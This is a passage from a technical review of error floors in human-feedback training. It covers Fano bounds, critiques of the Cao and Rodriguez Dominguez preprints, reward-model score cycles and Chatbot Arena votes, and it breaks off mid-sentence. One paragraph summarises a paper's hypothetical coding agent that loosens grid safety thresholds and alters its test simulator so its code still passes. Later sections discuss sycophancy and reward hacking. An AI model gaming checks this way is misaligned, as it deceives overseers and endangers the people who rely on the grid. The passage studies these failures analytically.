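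Their figures also confirm that the effective number doesn't predict accuracy. A mixed panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On a set of pairs about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The formula is more useful for statistical tests. When Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of answers on panels of 100 pairs, treating all the votes as independent produced a significant result in 79% of panels for one category of question, compared with 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

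*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested nine language models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5% of the 1,000 items, and their unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time. Dawid–Skene estimation scored 70.7% on these items, slightly worse than the 72.0% for majority voting, and beat majority voting by less than one percentage point on another dataset.

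For comparison, Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. By the formula, that implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.17. But these figures don't capture errors that most people share, because Kohli counts an answer as correct when it matches the majority of 100 human annotators. If 80 of them misread a sentence in the same way, their answer is counted as correct and the other 20 are counted as wrong. The dataset also doesn't record which person gave which label, so Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the pool. Labels drawn this way are nearly independent within each item, and the correlation mostly reflects differences in how much the items divide people. The same answer key also affects the models' figures, because some of their "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't share.

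Measuring shared human error requires a truth that doesn't come from a vote, such as the planted defects in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. If a majority vote had decided whether each program was sound, adding participants would have made the right verdict more likely on the task where 75% fixed the defect, but the wrong verdict almost certain on the task where only 8% did. The experiment had too few tasks to show how common it is for the majority to be wrong.

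More annotators also help when the target is a share of opinion, such as the 35% of people who find a lyric offensive. The standard error of the estimated share is 4.8 percentage points with a random sample of 100 people and 1.5 points with a random sample of 1,000. Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that good labelling practice can reduce the noise in such disagreement and keep the signal. If the annotators come from an unrepresentative group, a larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of that group's opinion.

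## Is there an error floor that no amount of data removes?

If every annotator misreads the same 10% of pairs, no number of votes can remove the error. Two single-author preprints argue more broadly that human feedback puts a floor under a model's error because people can convey only limited information about what they want. Cao's (September 2025) contains theorems but no experiments, while Rodriguez Dominguez's (February 2026) has both. Cao derives the floor from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the information in an observation to the chance of guessing wrong.

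### Fano's inequality

Suppose one of M equally likely targets is the true one, and someone guesses which one after seeing some labels. Let P be the probability that the guess is wrong, and let I be the information, in bits, that the labels carry about the target. The guesser's uncertainty is log₂ M bits before seeing the labels and log₂ M − I bits afterwards.

Someone who knows the answer could remove the remaining uncertainty in two steps. They would first say whether the guess is right, which conveys at most h(P) bits. If it is wrong, they would name the true target from the other M − 1, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The remaining uncertainty can't exceed the average total, so

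log₂ M − I ≤ h(P) + P log₂(M − 1).

Since h(P) is never more than 1, a simpler and slightly weaker form follows:

P ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

With two targets, log₂(M − 1) is zero and the first form becomes h(P) ≥ 1 − I. If a stored label carries 0.31 bits, the error rate is therefore at least 18.5%, which is exactly the error rate of someone who believes the label. The simpler form is useless here because its lower bound on P is negative.

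With 1,024 targets and 0.3 bits, the simpler form of Fano's inequality gives an error of at least 1 − 1.3/10 = 0.87, and the first form gives at least 0.94. Both bounds are valid, but Fano's inequality is often loose. For example, if the label has only two possible values, a guesser who sees one such label can name at most two different targets, one for each value, and so is wrong at least 99.8% of the time.

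Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call Fano's inequality "arguably the most versatile and widespread" tool for proving that no algorithm can do some task. To apply it to a continuous quantity, statisticians usually pick a finite set of well-separated values and show that even telling these apart is hard. The inequality counts a near miss as a complete failure. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) instead bounds the chance that a guess lands within a chosen distance of the truth. If up to 32 of the 1,024 targets are close enough to any guess to count as correct, log₂ 1,024 becomes log₂(1,024/32), and the floor on the error probability drops from 0.87 to 0.74.

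### Cao's lower bound

In Cao's bound, C is the smaller of the capacities of judging and recording, averaged over contexts. The proof uses a "codebook" of M targets, each paired with the action that suits it. The loss, a number from 0 to 1, is at most ε when the action matches the target and at least ε + Δ when it belongs to a different one. A further condition ensures that any other action can also be treated as a guess at one of the targets, with a loss of at least ε + Δ if that guess is wrong. The average loss then satisfies

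loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + log 2)/log M).

This is Fano's inequality multiplied by the loss from a wrong guess. If all that matters is whether the system identified the right target, ε is 0 and Δ is 1, so the bound for 1,024 targets and 0.3 bits is again 0.87.

For other losses the bound can be very weak. In Cao's ranking example, the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, and the most similar orders differ in only one of the 36 pairs, so Δ is 1/36. Even if the labels carry no information, the formula gives a floor of 2.6%, while a ranking made without information gets half the pairs wrong on average. A codebook of fewer, more distinct rankings can give a higher floor, and Cao defines an "information wall" as the highest floor that any codebook in a given collection yields.

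The formula doesn't include the number of labels. Cao concludes that, for fixed M and C, "more samples alone cannot lower the risk", and suggests this may help explain why some models become less truthful as they fit human feedback more closely.

### One label or many

The theorem is correct, but the number of labels does not appear in it because of how Cao sets up the problem. Each target is drawn independently, and the system sees the context and one label for that target before choosing its action. Labels for other targets can't help, so adding data only adds new targets, each with its own single label.

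If all the labels depend on one fixed value, the lower bound on error falls as labels are added. Suppose a developer has 1,024 hypotheses about what users want, and each label carries at most 0.3 bits about which is true, with independent errors. Then n labels carry at most 0.3n bits, and by Fano's inequality the probability of choosing the wrong hypothesis is at least 1 − (0.3n + 1)/10.

| Labels collected | Floor with a fresh target for each label | Floor with one fixed target |
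|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.87 | none |

Although there is no error floor, 30 labels may not be enough. Suppose the 1,024 hypotheses are all the combinations of ten yes-or-no priorities, and each label covers one priority with an 18.5% chance of error. With nine labels per priority, or 90 in all, majority votes get at least one priority wrong 13% of the time. With 21 per priority, or 210 in all, that falls to 0.5%, and more labels from the same imperfect annotators keep reducing it towards zero.

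Cao also rearranges the bound to find the capacity needed for a given loss. With 1,024 possible targets, an error rate of 5% requires at least 8.5 bits. Cao infers that serving many people's values, which makes the target more complex, requires proportionally better feedback. That follows if each target gets only one label. But if the target stays the same across labels, 29 labels of 0.3 bits each can together carry 8.5 bits, and doubling the number of possible targets raises the minimum number of labels by only about three.

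RLHF involves both kinds of target. The developers' priorities, such as how much accuracy matters compared with tone, stay the same from pair to pair, so evidence about them accumulates. Other targets are separate facts, such as whether cold-and-flu sachets contain paracetamol, and labels on geography questions provide no evidence about that. Each such fact can reasonably be modelled as a fresh target, but the developer can still ask several people about the same pair. Collecting only one label per target is a choice about how to spend the annotation budget, so an error floor that depends on it isn't a limit on human feedback in general.

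### Xing's bound grows with the data

Xing applies the same inequality to a fixed target and gets a bound that more labels can overcome. One of M reward functions, all equally likely at the start, generates every label. For label number t, let d_t be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label's distributions under any two of these reward functions. If d_t is small, the label looks almost the same whichever reward function is true. Xing proves that

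P ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n + log 2)/log M.

Every informative label adds to the sum, so the floor falls as data accumulates. The result also holds when developers choose each question after seeing the earlier answers.

When the attention multiplier β is small, d_t is roughly proportional to β². Suppose there are 1,024 reward functions, each of which sets every value difference Δ to either +1 or −1, and annotators have no default preference. Xing's bound then reaches zero after 14 labels at β = 1 and after 1,249 at β = 0.1. It reaches zero this early because it uses the largest divergence between any two hypotheses. Using each label's capacity instead keeps the floor above zero until 57 labels at β = 1 and about 5,000 at β = 0.1. By either calculation, inattention slows learning but doesn't stop it. The labels add nothing only when β = 0, and the floor then stays at 0.9 however many are collected.

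The two preprints therefore support different advice. On Cao's account, a developer has to increase the capacity of each label. On Xing's, a developer needs enough total information from attentive annotators, and many weak labels can replace a few good ones as long as β isn't zero.

### The upper bound rises with capacity

Cao pairs the floor with a ceiling based on PAC-Bayes theory, a family of theorems about how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. The theory compares two probability distributions over models, a prior Q that the developer fixes before seeing the data and a distribution P that training produces. With m training examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

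average loss on new data ≤ average training loss + √((KL(P‖Q) + log(1/δ))/2m),

where KL(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q. If training hardly moves the distribution, or if there are many examples, the second term is small.

Cao then shows that the expected divergence is at most mC plus three other terms. One, mI(U;S), measures what the context alone reveals about the targets. The other two cover what the model learns about the sample beyond the targets and how well the prior was chosen. Cao presents this as a link between floor and ceiling, because C appears in both.

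But a higher capacity C lowers the floor and raises this version of the ceiling, so better feedback widens the interval between them. The capacity term also grows in proportion to m, which cancels the m in the denominator. If the other terms are negligible and the bound only has to hold on average over datasets, the penalty approaches √(C/2), with C in nats. That is 0.32 for 0.3-bit labels and 0.59 for 1-bit labels. Above about 2.9 bits, the penalty exceeds 1, and the ceiling is then useless because the loss can't exceed 1. To make the bound hold for roughly nine datasets in ten, Cao's method multiplies the penalty by about 3.2, which raises it above 1 even for 0.3-bit labels.

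Better labels may also reduce the training loss, but the theorem doesn't show by how much. Cao substitutes mC for the actual divergence, which gives a penalty that doesn't shrink with more data. In the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound the penalty can shrink, because a developer can use the actual divergence, which may be much smaller than mC.

The floor and the ceiling also measure different losses unless further conditions hold. The floor applies to loss against the target, while the ceiling applies to a loss the developer can calculate from labels. Cao makes the two losses equal by defining the label-based loss as the expected true loss given the label. To calculate it, the developer would need to know how likely each target is given each label, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

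### A theorem that assumes its floor

Rodriguez Dominguez calls a learner "human-bounded" if its excess error stays above zero however much data it gets. Let R* be a model's average loss against the target, and R_H its average loss against the human signal. The main theorem has three assumptions, along with some technical conditions:

1. All information about the target during training comes through the human signal.
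2. With enough data, training reaches the lowest possible R_H.
3. Every model with the lowest R_H has an R* at least γ_H above the best possible, and γ_H is greater than zero.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the model's R* stays at least γ_H above the best possible, even with unlimited data. The third assumption is already that this holds for every model that training could end up with. The second only ensures that training ends up with one of them, and the proof never uses the first. The theorem is valid, but it doesn't show that noisy or limited feedback produces a positive γ_H.

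The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the error floor is positive whenever the human signal isn't "sufficient", meaning that it omits some information about the target. Independent random errors are a counterexample. If each label has an 18.5% chance of being wrong, the more common label for each question is still the correct one. The model that fits the labels best is therefore also correct, so the floor γ_H is zero even though each label omits more than two-thirds of a bit.

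### Noise, preference distortion and compression

Rodriguez Dominguez divides the floor into three parts that add up: annotation noise, preference distortion and semantic compression. As an illustration, the paper writes the human signal as

signal = target + random noise + systematic bias + compression error,

where compression error is the change caused by squeezing the target into whatever people can express. The paper calls this equation heuristic, but it is still useful for testing the split.

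Suppose the target is a score, the training penalty is squared error, and the learner is flexible enough to predict the average signal for every input. Zero-mean noise averages out, so it doesn't raise the floor. Bias and compression remain, but their combined squared error isn't generally the sum of their separate squared errors. If annotators give one point too many for a warm tone and compression lowers the score by one point, the errors cancel. If both raise the score by one point, the squared error is 4, compared with 1 for either alone.

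Noise can even reduce the loss from compression. Suppose an answer deserves 7.4 but the form accepts only whole numbers. If every annotator thinks 7.4, they all record 7, and more labels don't help. If their opinions are instead spread evenly between 6.9 and 7.9, then 60% record 7 and 40% record 8, and the average is 7.4. (The paper's equation adds noise after compression, which rules this out.)

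The three categories are still a reasonable checklist of what can go wrong with labels. But a developer who measured each one couldn't add the results to get the error floor, and random noise should be listed separately because more data can fix it.

### Six frameworks

The paper says that six branches of theory independently lead to the same floor, but two of them again assume the gap. The version based on operators (maps from one function to another) starts from a non-zero difference between what people convey and the truth. The PAC-Bayes version assumes that every model that is best by human standards falls short of the best possible by a positive amount.

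The information-theoretic version uses rate–distortion theory, which gives the least information needed to describe something within a given average error. Rodriguez Dominguez applies it to the information that a model's parameters contain about the target, but a model also gets information from the question it has to answer. Suppose a trained model is given two new answers in random order and has to pick the correct one. Its parameters contain no information about whether the correct answer comes first, because the order was chosen after training. The paper's inequality then implies that no model could do better than guessing. But the parameters can contain information about the rule for telling good answers from bad ones, and many labels can contribute to that.

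The version for RLHF has a simpler counterexample. It defines the value that people reward as U* + B, where U* is a policy's true value and B is human bias. According to its Theorem 7, whenever B varies between policies, the policy that people reward most has a lower true value than the best one. Suppose the policies are the numbers x from 0 to 1, and U* = B = x. People then reward 2x, which is highest at x = 1, where the true value is also highest, so they reward the best policy most even though the bias varies. In practice, annotators who overrate politeness still reward the best model most if it is also the most polite.

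The proof shows that the chosen policy and the truly best policy have equal biases, then wrongly extends this to all policies. In the counterexample, these two are the same policy, so their biases must be equal, but the biases of other policies can be anything from 0 to 1.

A bias causes harm only if it favours some worse policy by more than that policy falls short in true value. Even then the harm may be small. If the true value is U* = −(x − 0.5)² and the bias is B = 0.2x, the policy with the highest reward moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and loses only 0.01 in true value. Doubling the bias moves it twice as far and quadruples the loss.

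The two remaining versions describe a real floor. In the causal version, two different targets produce exactly the same distribution of human signals on some inputs, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If one target has a 70% chance of being true and the other 30%, any learner that relies on the labels alone will be wrong at least 30% of the time on those inputs. The version based on category theory gives a similar floor for scores. If two answers deserve 9 and 3 but look identical to people, a model that uses only what people can express must give both the same score, which will be off by at least 3 for one of them.

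### What the experiments measured

Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small language models as reward models on a public set of human preferences and tested whether they chose the preferred answer in pairs held back from training. Hybrid versions combined the reward model's score with a score from another language model.

| Training pairs | BERT-tiny, human labels only | DistilRoBERTa, human labels only | RoBERTa-base, human labels only |
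|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.373 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| 4,000 | 0.410 | 0.406 | 0.397 |
| 8,000 | 0.429 | 0.446 | 0.444 |
| 16,000 | 0.437 | 0.441 | 0.457 |

Accuracy across all the tests on this data, including the hybrids, ranged from 0.35 to 0.47, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. With 300 test pairs, the paper's default, random guessing would score below 0.44 only about 2% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Reversing every choice of the worst model would have raised its accuracy from 0.349 to 0.651. Missing information can reduce accuracy to chance but not consistently below it, so a fault in the training or scoring seems more likely. In a separate test, flipping 40% of the training labels changed BERT-tiny's accuracy only from 0.399 to 0.389, which suggests that it had learned little from the labels.

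The results don't show a floor either. Two of the three models were still improving at 16,000 pairs, and the third had slipped by only half a percentage point. The paper says that hybrids matched or beat human-only training at every size, but human-only training is slightly ahead in four of the paper's twelve comparisons. The test also scored the models against human preferences, so it couldn't have detected a gap between those preferences and a separate target.

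Another experiment used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. For each problem, a model had written one correct and one incorrect solution. A reward model standing in for human supervision picked the correct solution 69.6% of the time. Rodriguez Dominguez then mixed its score with a second score, which was 1 if the solution's final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise.

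| Weight on the answer key | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.696 |
| 0.25 | 0.868 |
| 0.5 | 0.983 |
| 0.75 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 |

A system that is shown which solution matches the answer key will pick that solution, so the rise to 100% was guaranteed. This illustrates the theorem's exception for other sources of information, but it doesn't show that the original 30.4% error was a floor. Testing that would have required adding human labels and checking whether the error stopped falling.

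On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the human-only score was 0.481 and the score from program test results alone was 1.000. Mixing the two left the score at 0.481, which the paper attributes to a normalisation step that cancelled the added signal. In a synthetic task with a known reward function, accuracy stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 whatever the mixture. These experiments neither support nor refute the claim that human feedback imposes an error floor.

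### How many bits would safe behaviour need?

A finite dataset can contain too little information even if there is no permanent error floor. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a designer must convey about the true reward before a very capable agent could safely maximise an approximation of it. The paper considers rewards that depend only on outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance.

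One example is a coding agent that manages the software of an electricity grid. The designer rewards it for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to do this much damage, because it would lack the skill.

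True reward runs from −1 to 1, and the paper assumes that most outcomes are worth close to 0. Let v be a low baseline: roughly, the average true reward when a capable agent maximises a reward function chosen without any knowledge of what the designer wants, plus half a standard deviation. Let s be a safety threshold between v and the value of the status quo. Finally, let a be the attainability, the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome. If the agent achieves at least s on average, the approximate reward must contain at least

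(1/a) × [s log₂(s/v) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − v))]

bits of information about the true reward.

The term in brackets is roughly the amount of information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If only one in a million is reachable, naming one safe outcome is almost useless, and the approximate reward has to rank safe outcomes highly enough to cover about a million situations.

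With s = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the bracketed term is 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the designer has to supply about 4 million bits. At 0.31 bits per label, that would take at least 13 million labels. The 40,476 six-grade labels in NVIDIA's dataset could hold at most about 105,000 bits.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. They define an outcome as a full record of future prompts, data and logs, and say that specifying one might take terabytes and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions. But the formula depends on the information needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough, however long the logs are. Terabytes would be necessary only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. Safe outcomes could be that rare, since nearly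 all possible logs are gibberish, but a model trained on ordinary logs may need few human labels to rule out gibberish.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout in one city is bad would give no information about a blackout in the next. The paper relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The factor 1/a then depends on how easily an agent can reach a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that the factor could still be in the millions or billions, because similar outcomes may be attainable in the same circumstances. But if "the grid works normally" is one large group that an agent can almost always reach, the factor is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The result therefore depends on how well judgements about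 one outcome carry over to others, a question the paper leaves to future work.

The paper's bound is a required number of bits, which enough informative labels could in principle supply. It applies to an agent that maximises a fixed objective without restraint. The paper proves that for any positive number of bits, some approximate reward improves on the status quo if the designer limits how hard the agent optimises. This result assumes that the designer's equally good starting policies sometimes differ in true value. Feedback that continues while the agent works would also reduce what the designer has to specify at the start.

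Nayebi, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, proves a related lower bound on how much people and AI systems must communicate to reach approximate agreement on many objectives. When there are enough objectives or participants, no amount of computing power removes the need for this communication. This bound, too, is on communication and doesn't imply that some error must always remain.

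Estimates of how much data is needed can easily confuse the amount that is necessary with the amount that is enough. A forum post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, calculates that learning human values from demonstrations would take at least 20 billion of them if values have 1,000 dimensions, and about 200 times fewer if they have 10. But its formula gives a number that is enough, so the number necessary could be much lower. One commenter also objects that a concept can occupy a single direction inside a trained model and still take a lot of information to teach to someone who has never encountered it.

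### When a floor is real

Suppose the true value is one of a finite list, and a developer knows how likely each label is under each value. If every two values on the list give different label probabilities on at least one question, the developer can keep asking independent annotators those questions, and the chance of picking the wrong value falls towards zero. There is a permanent error floor only if two values give the same label probabilities on every question, because then no number of labels can separate them. A low capacity per label doesn't show that such a floor exists.

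Annotators can produce identical labels when they ignore a difference. If they do so on 20% of pairs (β = 0), and each answer is equally likely to be better, a model that relies on labels alone will get half of those pairs wrong, so its overall error rate can't fall below 10%. At β = 0.01 there is no permanent floor, but the developer may never be able to afford enough labels to benefit.

An error floor can arise when the developer doesn't know the annotators' defaults. Xing proved that any proposed values then fit the labels under some set of defaults. Errors that annotators share have the same effect, because a pair in which B only looks better gets the same votes as a pair in which B is better.

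Differences between people can create an error floor even if everyone knows exactly what they prefer. Suppose 51 people slightly prefer policy A and 49 strongly prefer policy B. If everyone votes for the policy they prefer, the result is 51 to 49 however much the minority cares, so the votes can't show which policy would give people more satisfaction on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* measures this loss as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction a training method achieves. It reports that the lowest ratio any method can guarantee is about half the Bradley–Terry temperature, which is higher when people choose their preferred option more consistently. Consistent choices make the guarantee worse because they reveal less about how strongly people feel.

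The same research found that the ratio for standard RLHF can grow exponentially with this temperature. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, re-examines that result for RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can be, and describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The size of the loss therefore depends on the training method, but when a majority has a mild preference, a method that uses only the votes can't determine whether the minority's opposing preference is mild or very strong.

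Collecting a different kind of label can remove such a floor. Asking the 49 how much they care distinguishes cases in which they vote the same way, if they answer honestly. Telling annotators to look up what cold-and-flu sachets contain also distinguishes the paracetamol pair. After that, more labels from annotators who check will reduce the error again.

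## How much of what the labels carry reaches the learned model?

Even if every annotator checks the claim about sachets, training can lose what they found, because a reward model reduces all their choices to one score per answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds that annotators prefer A to B equal the difference between the answers' scores, r(A) − r(B), so one set of scores has to fit every pair.

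Only the differences between scores matter, so a model scoring m answers has only m − 1 numbers to adjust. But the answers form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own vote share. For the nine answers in the longest InstructGPT rankings, the model has to fit 36 vote shares with 8 numbers.

### What a single score can't hold

Xing shows that a set of scores can reproduce every vote share exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. The log-odds for each comparison are those of annotators preferring the first answer to the second.

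If each log-odds is the difference between two answers' scores, the log-odds around any loop sum to zero. With three answers, for example, (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0. Conversely, if the log-odds around every loop sum to zero, we can assign scores by setting one answer's score to zero and adding log-odds along a path of comparisons to each other answer. This works because all paths to an answer give it the same score.

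Votes can pass this test and still mislead. If annotators like B's warm tone equally in every comparison, the tone raises B's score and all the loops still sum to zero. Votes usually fail the test when the attention multiplier β differs between pairs, so that some differences count for more than others.

Scores can also fail when a developer pools people who disagree. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts an even split for every pair. Knowing the real vote shares would make each vote 0.08 bits less uncertain than a coin toss, but the scores keep none of that information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that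 a score fitted to pooled votes reflects a rule for combining people's preferences, not a neutral "human preference".

Disagreement between people may be the more common cause of such cycles. For *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that score videos, people compared the output of three video generators on 80 prompts, in three passes. The three choices for a prompt formed a cycle in 5 of 240 cases, while random choices would have produced about 60. But agreement between passes averaged 59%, so the rankings were consistent within each pass but differed between passes.

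Developers can't tell from pairwise votes which groups of annotators exist. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, but votes on the three pairs give only three vote shares, too few to determine how common each ranking is. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers need rankings of three or more answers to identify such groups.

Preference labels can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A developer can represent this cycle by giving each answer several numbers instead of one, as in the general preference models that *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes. But none of the three answers is best, so the developer also needs a new rule for what the policy should aim at.

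### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

The scores in Xing's main example come out in the wrong order, even though it has no defaults and no majority cycle. Answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Attention differs between pairs, and ε, a small positive number, sets the overall strength of the signal. The last two columns use ε = 0.4.

| Pair | True difference | Attention β | Log-odds for the better answer | Actual votes for it | Votes the fitted scores predict |
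|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% | 75% |

In every pair, most annotators choose the better answer. But no scores can fit all three vote shares, because score differences around the loop from A to B to C and back to A must sum to zero, and the differences implied by these vote shares sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε.

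Training settles on the scores for which each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For small log-odds, the chance of winning is about one half plus a quarter of the log-odds, so it is enough to match the log-odds totals. Suppose the developer collects the same number of votes for each pair. Let x and y be the scores of A and B, and let C's score be zero. Then

A: (x − y) + x = ε + ε, so 2x − y = 2ε

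B: (y − x) + y = −ε + 5ε, so 2y − x = 4ε.

The solution is x = 8/3 ε and y = 10/3 ε, so B outranks A because its wide win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The approximation is rough at ε = 0.4, but the exact scores, 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, are in the same order.

More votes in the same proportions would only bring the scores closer to these values. The labels contain enough information to rank the answers correctly, since a method that followed the majority in each pair would do so, but training loses that information.

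The result also depends on which pairs the developer chooses. For small ε, the reversal disappears if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. If they never compare A with B, scores of ε for A and 5ε for B fit the other two pairs perfectly, but the ranking is still wrong. Many preference datasets contain only two answers per prompt, so the answers form no loops and the test can't be applied. The scores can then fit each pair separately, and conflicts arise only because one network has to score answers to many prompts by the same criteria.

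Checking for majority cycles wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the majorities in Xing's example already form a consistent ranking. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) describes a test that can provide positive evidence of such a ranking, but a single score requires a stronger condition. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. In Xing's example, A gets only 60% of the votes against C, while B gets 88% against C.

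*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this stronger condition on the preferences of language models and found violations beyond sampling noise in nearly all cases. That is a warning for developers who use AI judges to produce labels, but the test didn't cover human preferences.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

To see how much a single score loses in practice, Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where the items compared are whole language models. The data had 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing excluded ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

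Xing then split the log-odds into a part that some set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that none can. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. Sampling noise alone also produces cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and was rarely as high as in the real votes (p = 0.008). The real votes are therefore unlikely to come from a single score per model.

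The loss is small, though. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after correcting for noise. Xing approximates this loss, in nats, as one-eighth of the average squared cyclic log-odds. By the same approximation, knowing all the vote shares provides about 0.09 bits per comparison more than assuming every pair is even, so the scores keep nearly all of that information. In the three-answer example, the cyclic share is 31% and the loss at ε = 0.4 is about 0.06 bits.

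Developers who rank whole models by Arena votes therefore lose little, on average, by using one score per model. The average could hide a few reversals, but no loop of three models stood out more than chance would explain. The Arena analysis doesn't measure the loss for reward models, which score individual answers.

The evidence that the cycles are real is also fairly fragile. The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 or 200, but it weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side, and it disappeared when Xing also included sparsely compared pairs. Xing cautions that the votes combine many prompts and many people, either of which could produce cycles without any differences in attention. Xing also cautions that the platform chose which models to pair. The data are stronger evidence against a single score than for Xing's explanation.

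### Does residual information explain sycophancy?

A trained model can also absorb features of the labels that have nothing to do with the target. Cao separates these with an identity:

I(D;θ) = I(V;θ) + I(D;θ|V).

Here D is the whole training set and V is the list of targets. The first term on the right is the information the model has learned about the targets. The second, which Cao calls residual information, is any other information the model contains about the training set. The identity holds whenever the model depends on the targets only through the training set.

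Suppose a model memorises every label in a dataset where 18.5% of labels are wrong and the two labels are equally common. Leaving the prompts aside, it stores 1 bit per label, of which 0.31 bits are about the target and 0.69 bits record which labels are wrong.

Cao argues that limited human capacity caps the first term, so further optimisation fits the residual instead. Cao links this to sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted, but does not test the link.

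The argument treats random errors and shared bias as the same thing. Cao defines the residual as information about "the particular sample", then labels it "channel noise/bias". But a bias that appears in every possible sample provides no information about a particular one. Suppose annotators always favour the answer that agrees with the user, and training on any large set of their labels produces the same parameters, which also favour agreement. The residual is zero because those parameters contain no information about which training set the developer used, but the model is still sycophantic. The memorising model has a large residual even though its errors don't favour agreement or anything else.

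The size of the residual would still be a poor guide to the harm if the developer instead treated the annotators' bias as unknown at the start, so that learning it added to the residual. Learning whether the annotators favour agreement would add at most 1 bit for the whole dataset, while memorised errors add 0.69 bits per label.

Another difficulty is Cao's starting point, a model with near-zero training loss but a high floor on its true loss. Under the definition of training loss that Cao needs to compare the floor with the ceiling, the average training loss can't be expected to fall below the floor either, so near-zero training loss would be a fluke. With an ordinary training loss, a model that has learned a shared bias can fit both the training labels and new labels well, without overfitting.

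Held-out labels can therefore help to tell these explanations apart. A model that has memorised random errors predicts new labels less well than the ones it trained on, but a sycophantic reward model may predict both equally well, because both sets of labels come from people with the same bias.

Shared bias reaches the model because standard training methods fit it to the labels. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, show this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preferences without a separate reward model. Standard DPO matches the model's predicted choices to the distribution of recorded labels, including any flipped ones. The paper also proposes a version that gives less weight to labels with a low probability under the model. This version relies on the assumption that a correct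 model would give flipped labels almost no probability. If most annotators miss the error about sachets, a model trained on their votes will give the careful annotator's label a low probability, and training with this version may then give that label less weight.

Cao's mechanism is more plausible for some kinds of reward hacking. A policy that searches hard for high scores may find answers that the reward model overrates because of chance patterns in its training sample. The problem's size depends on how many labels the developer has and how hard the policy searches.

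### More labels or more optimisation?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study two quantities, M and K, together in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. K is the optimisation budget, which limits how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats. Best-of-N selection is one simple way to use this budget. The system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For large N, this gives a K of about ln N − 1, or about 8 nats for 8,192 answers.

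In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to any given prompt with probability p. The average gain in true reward over the starting policy is then at most

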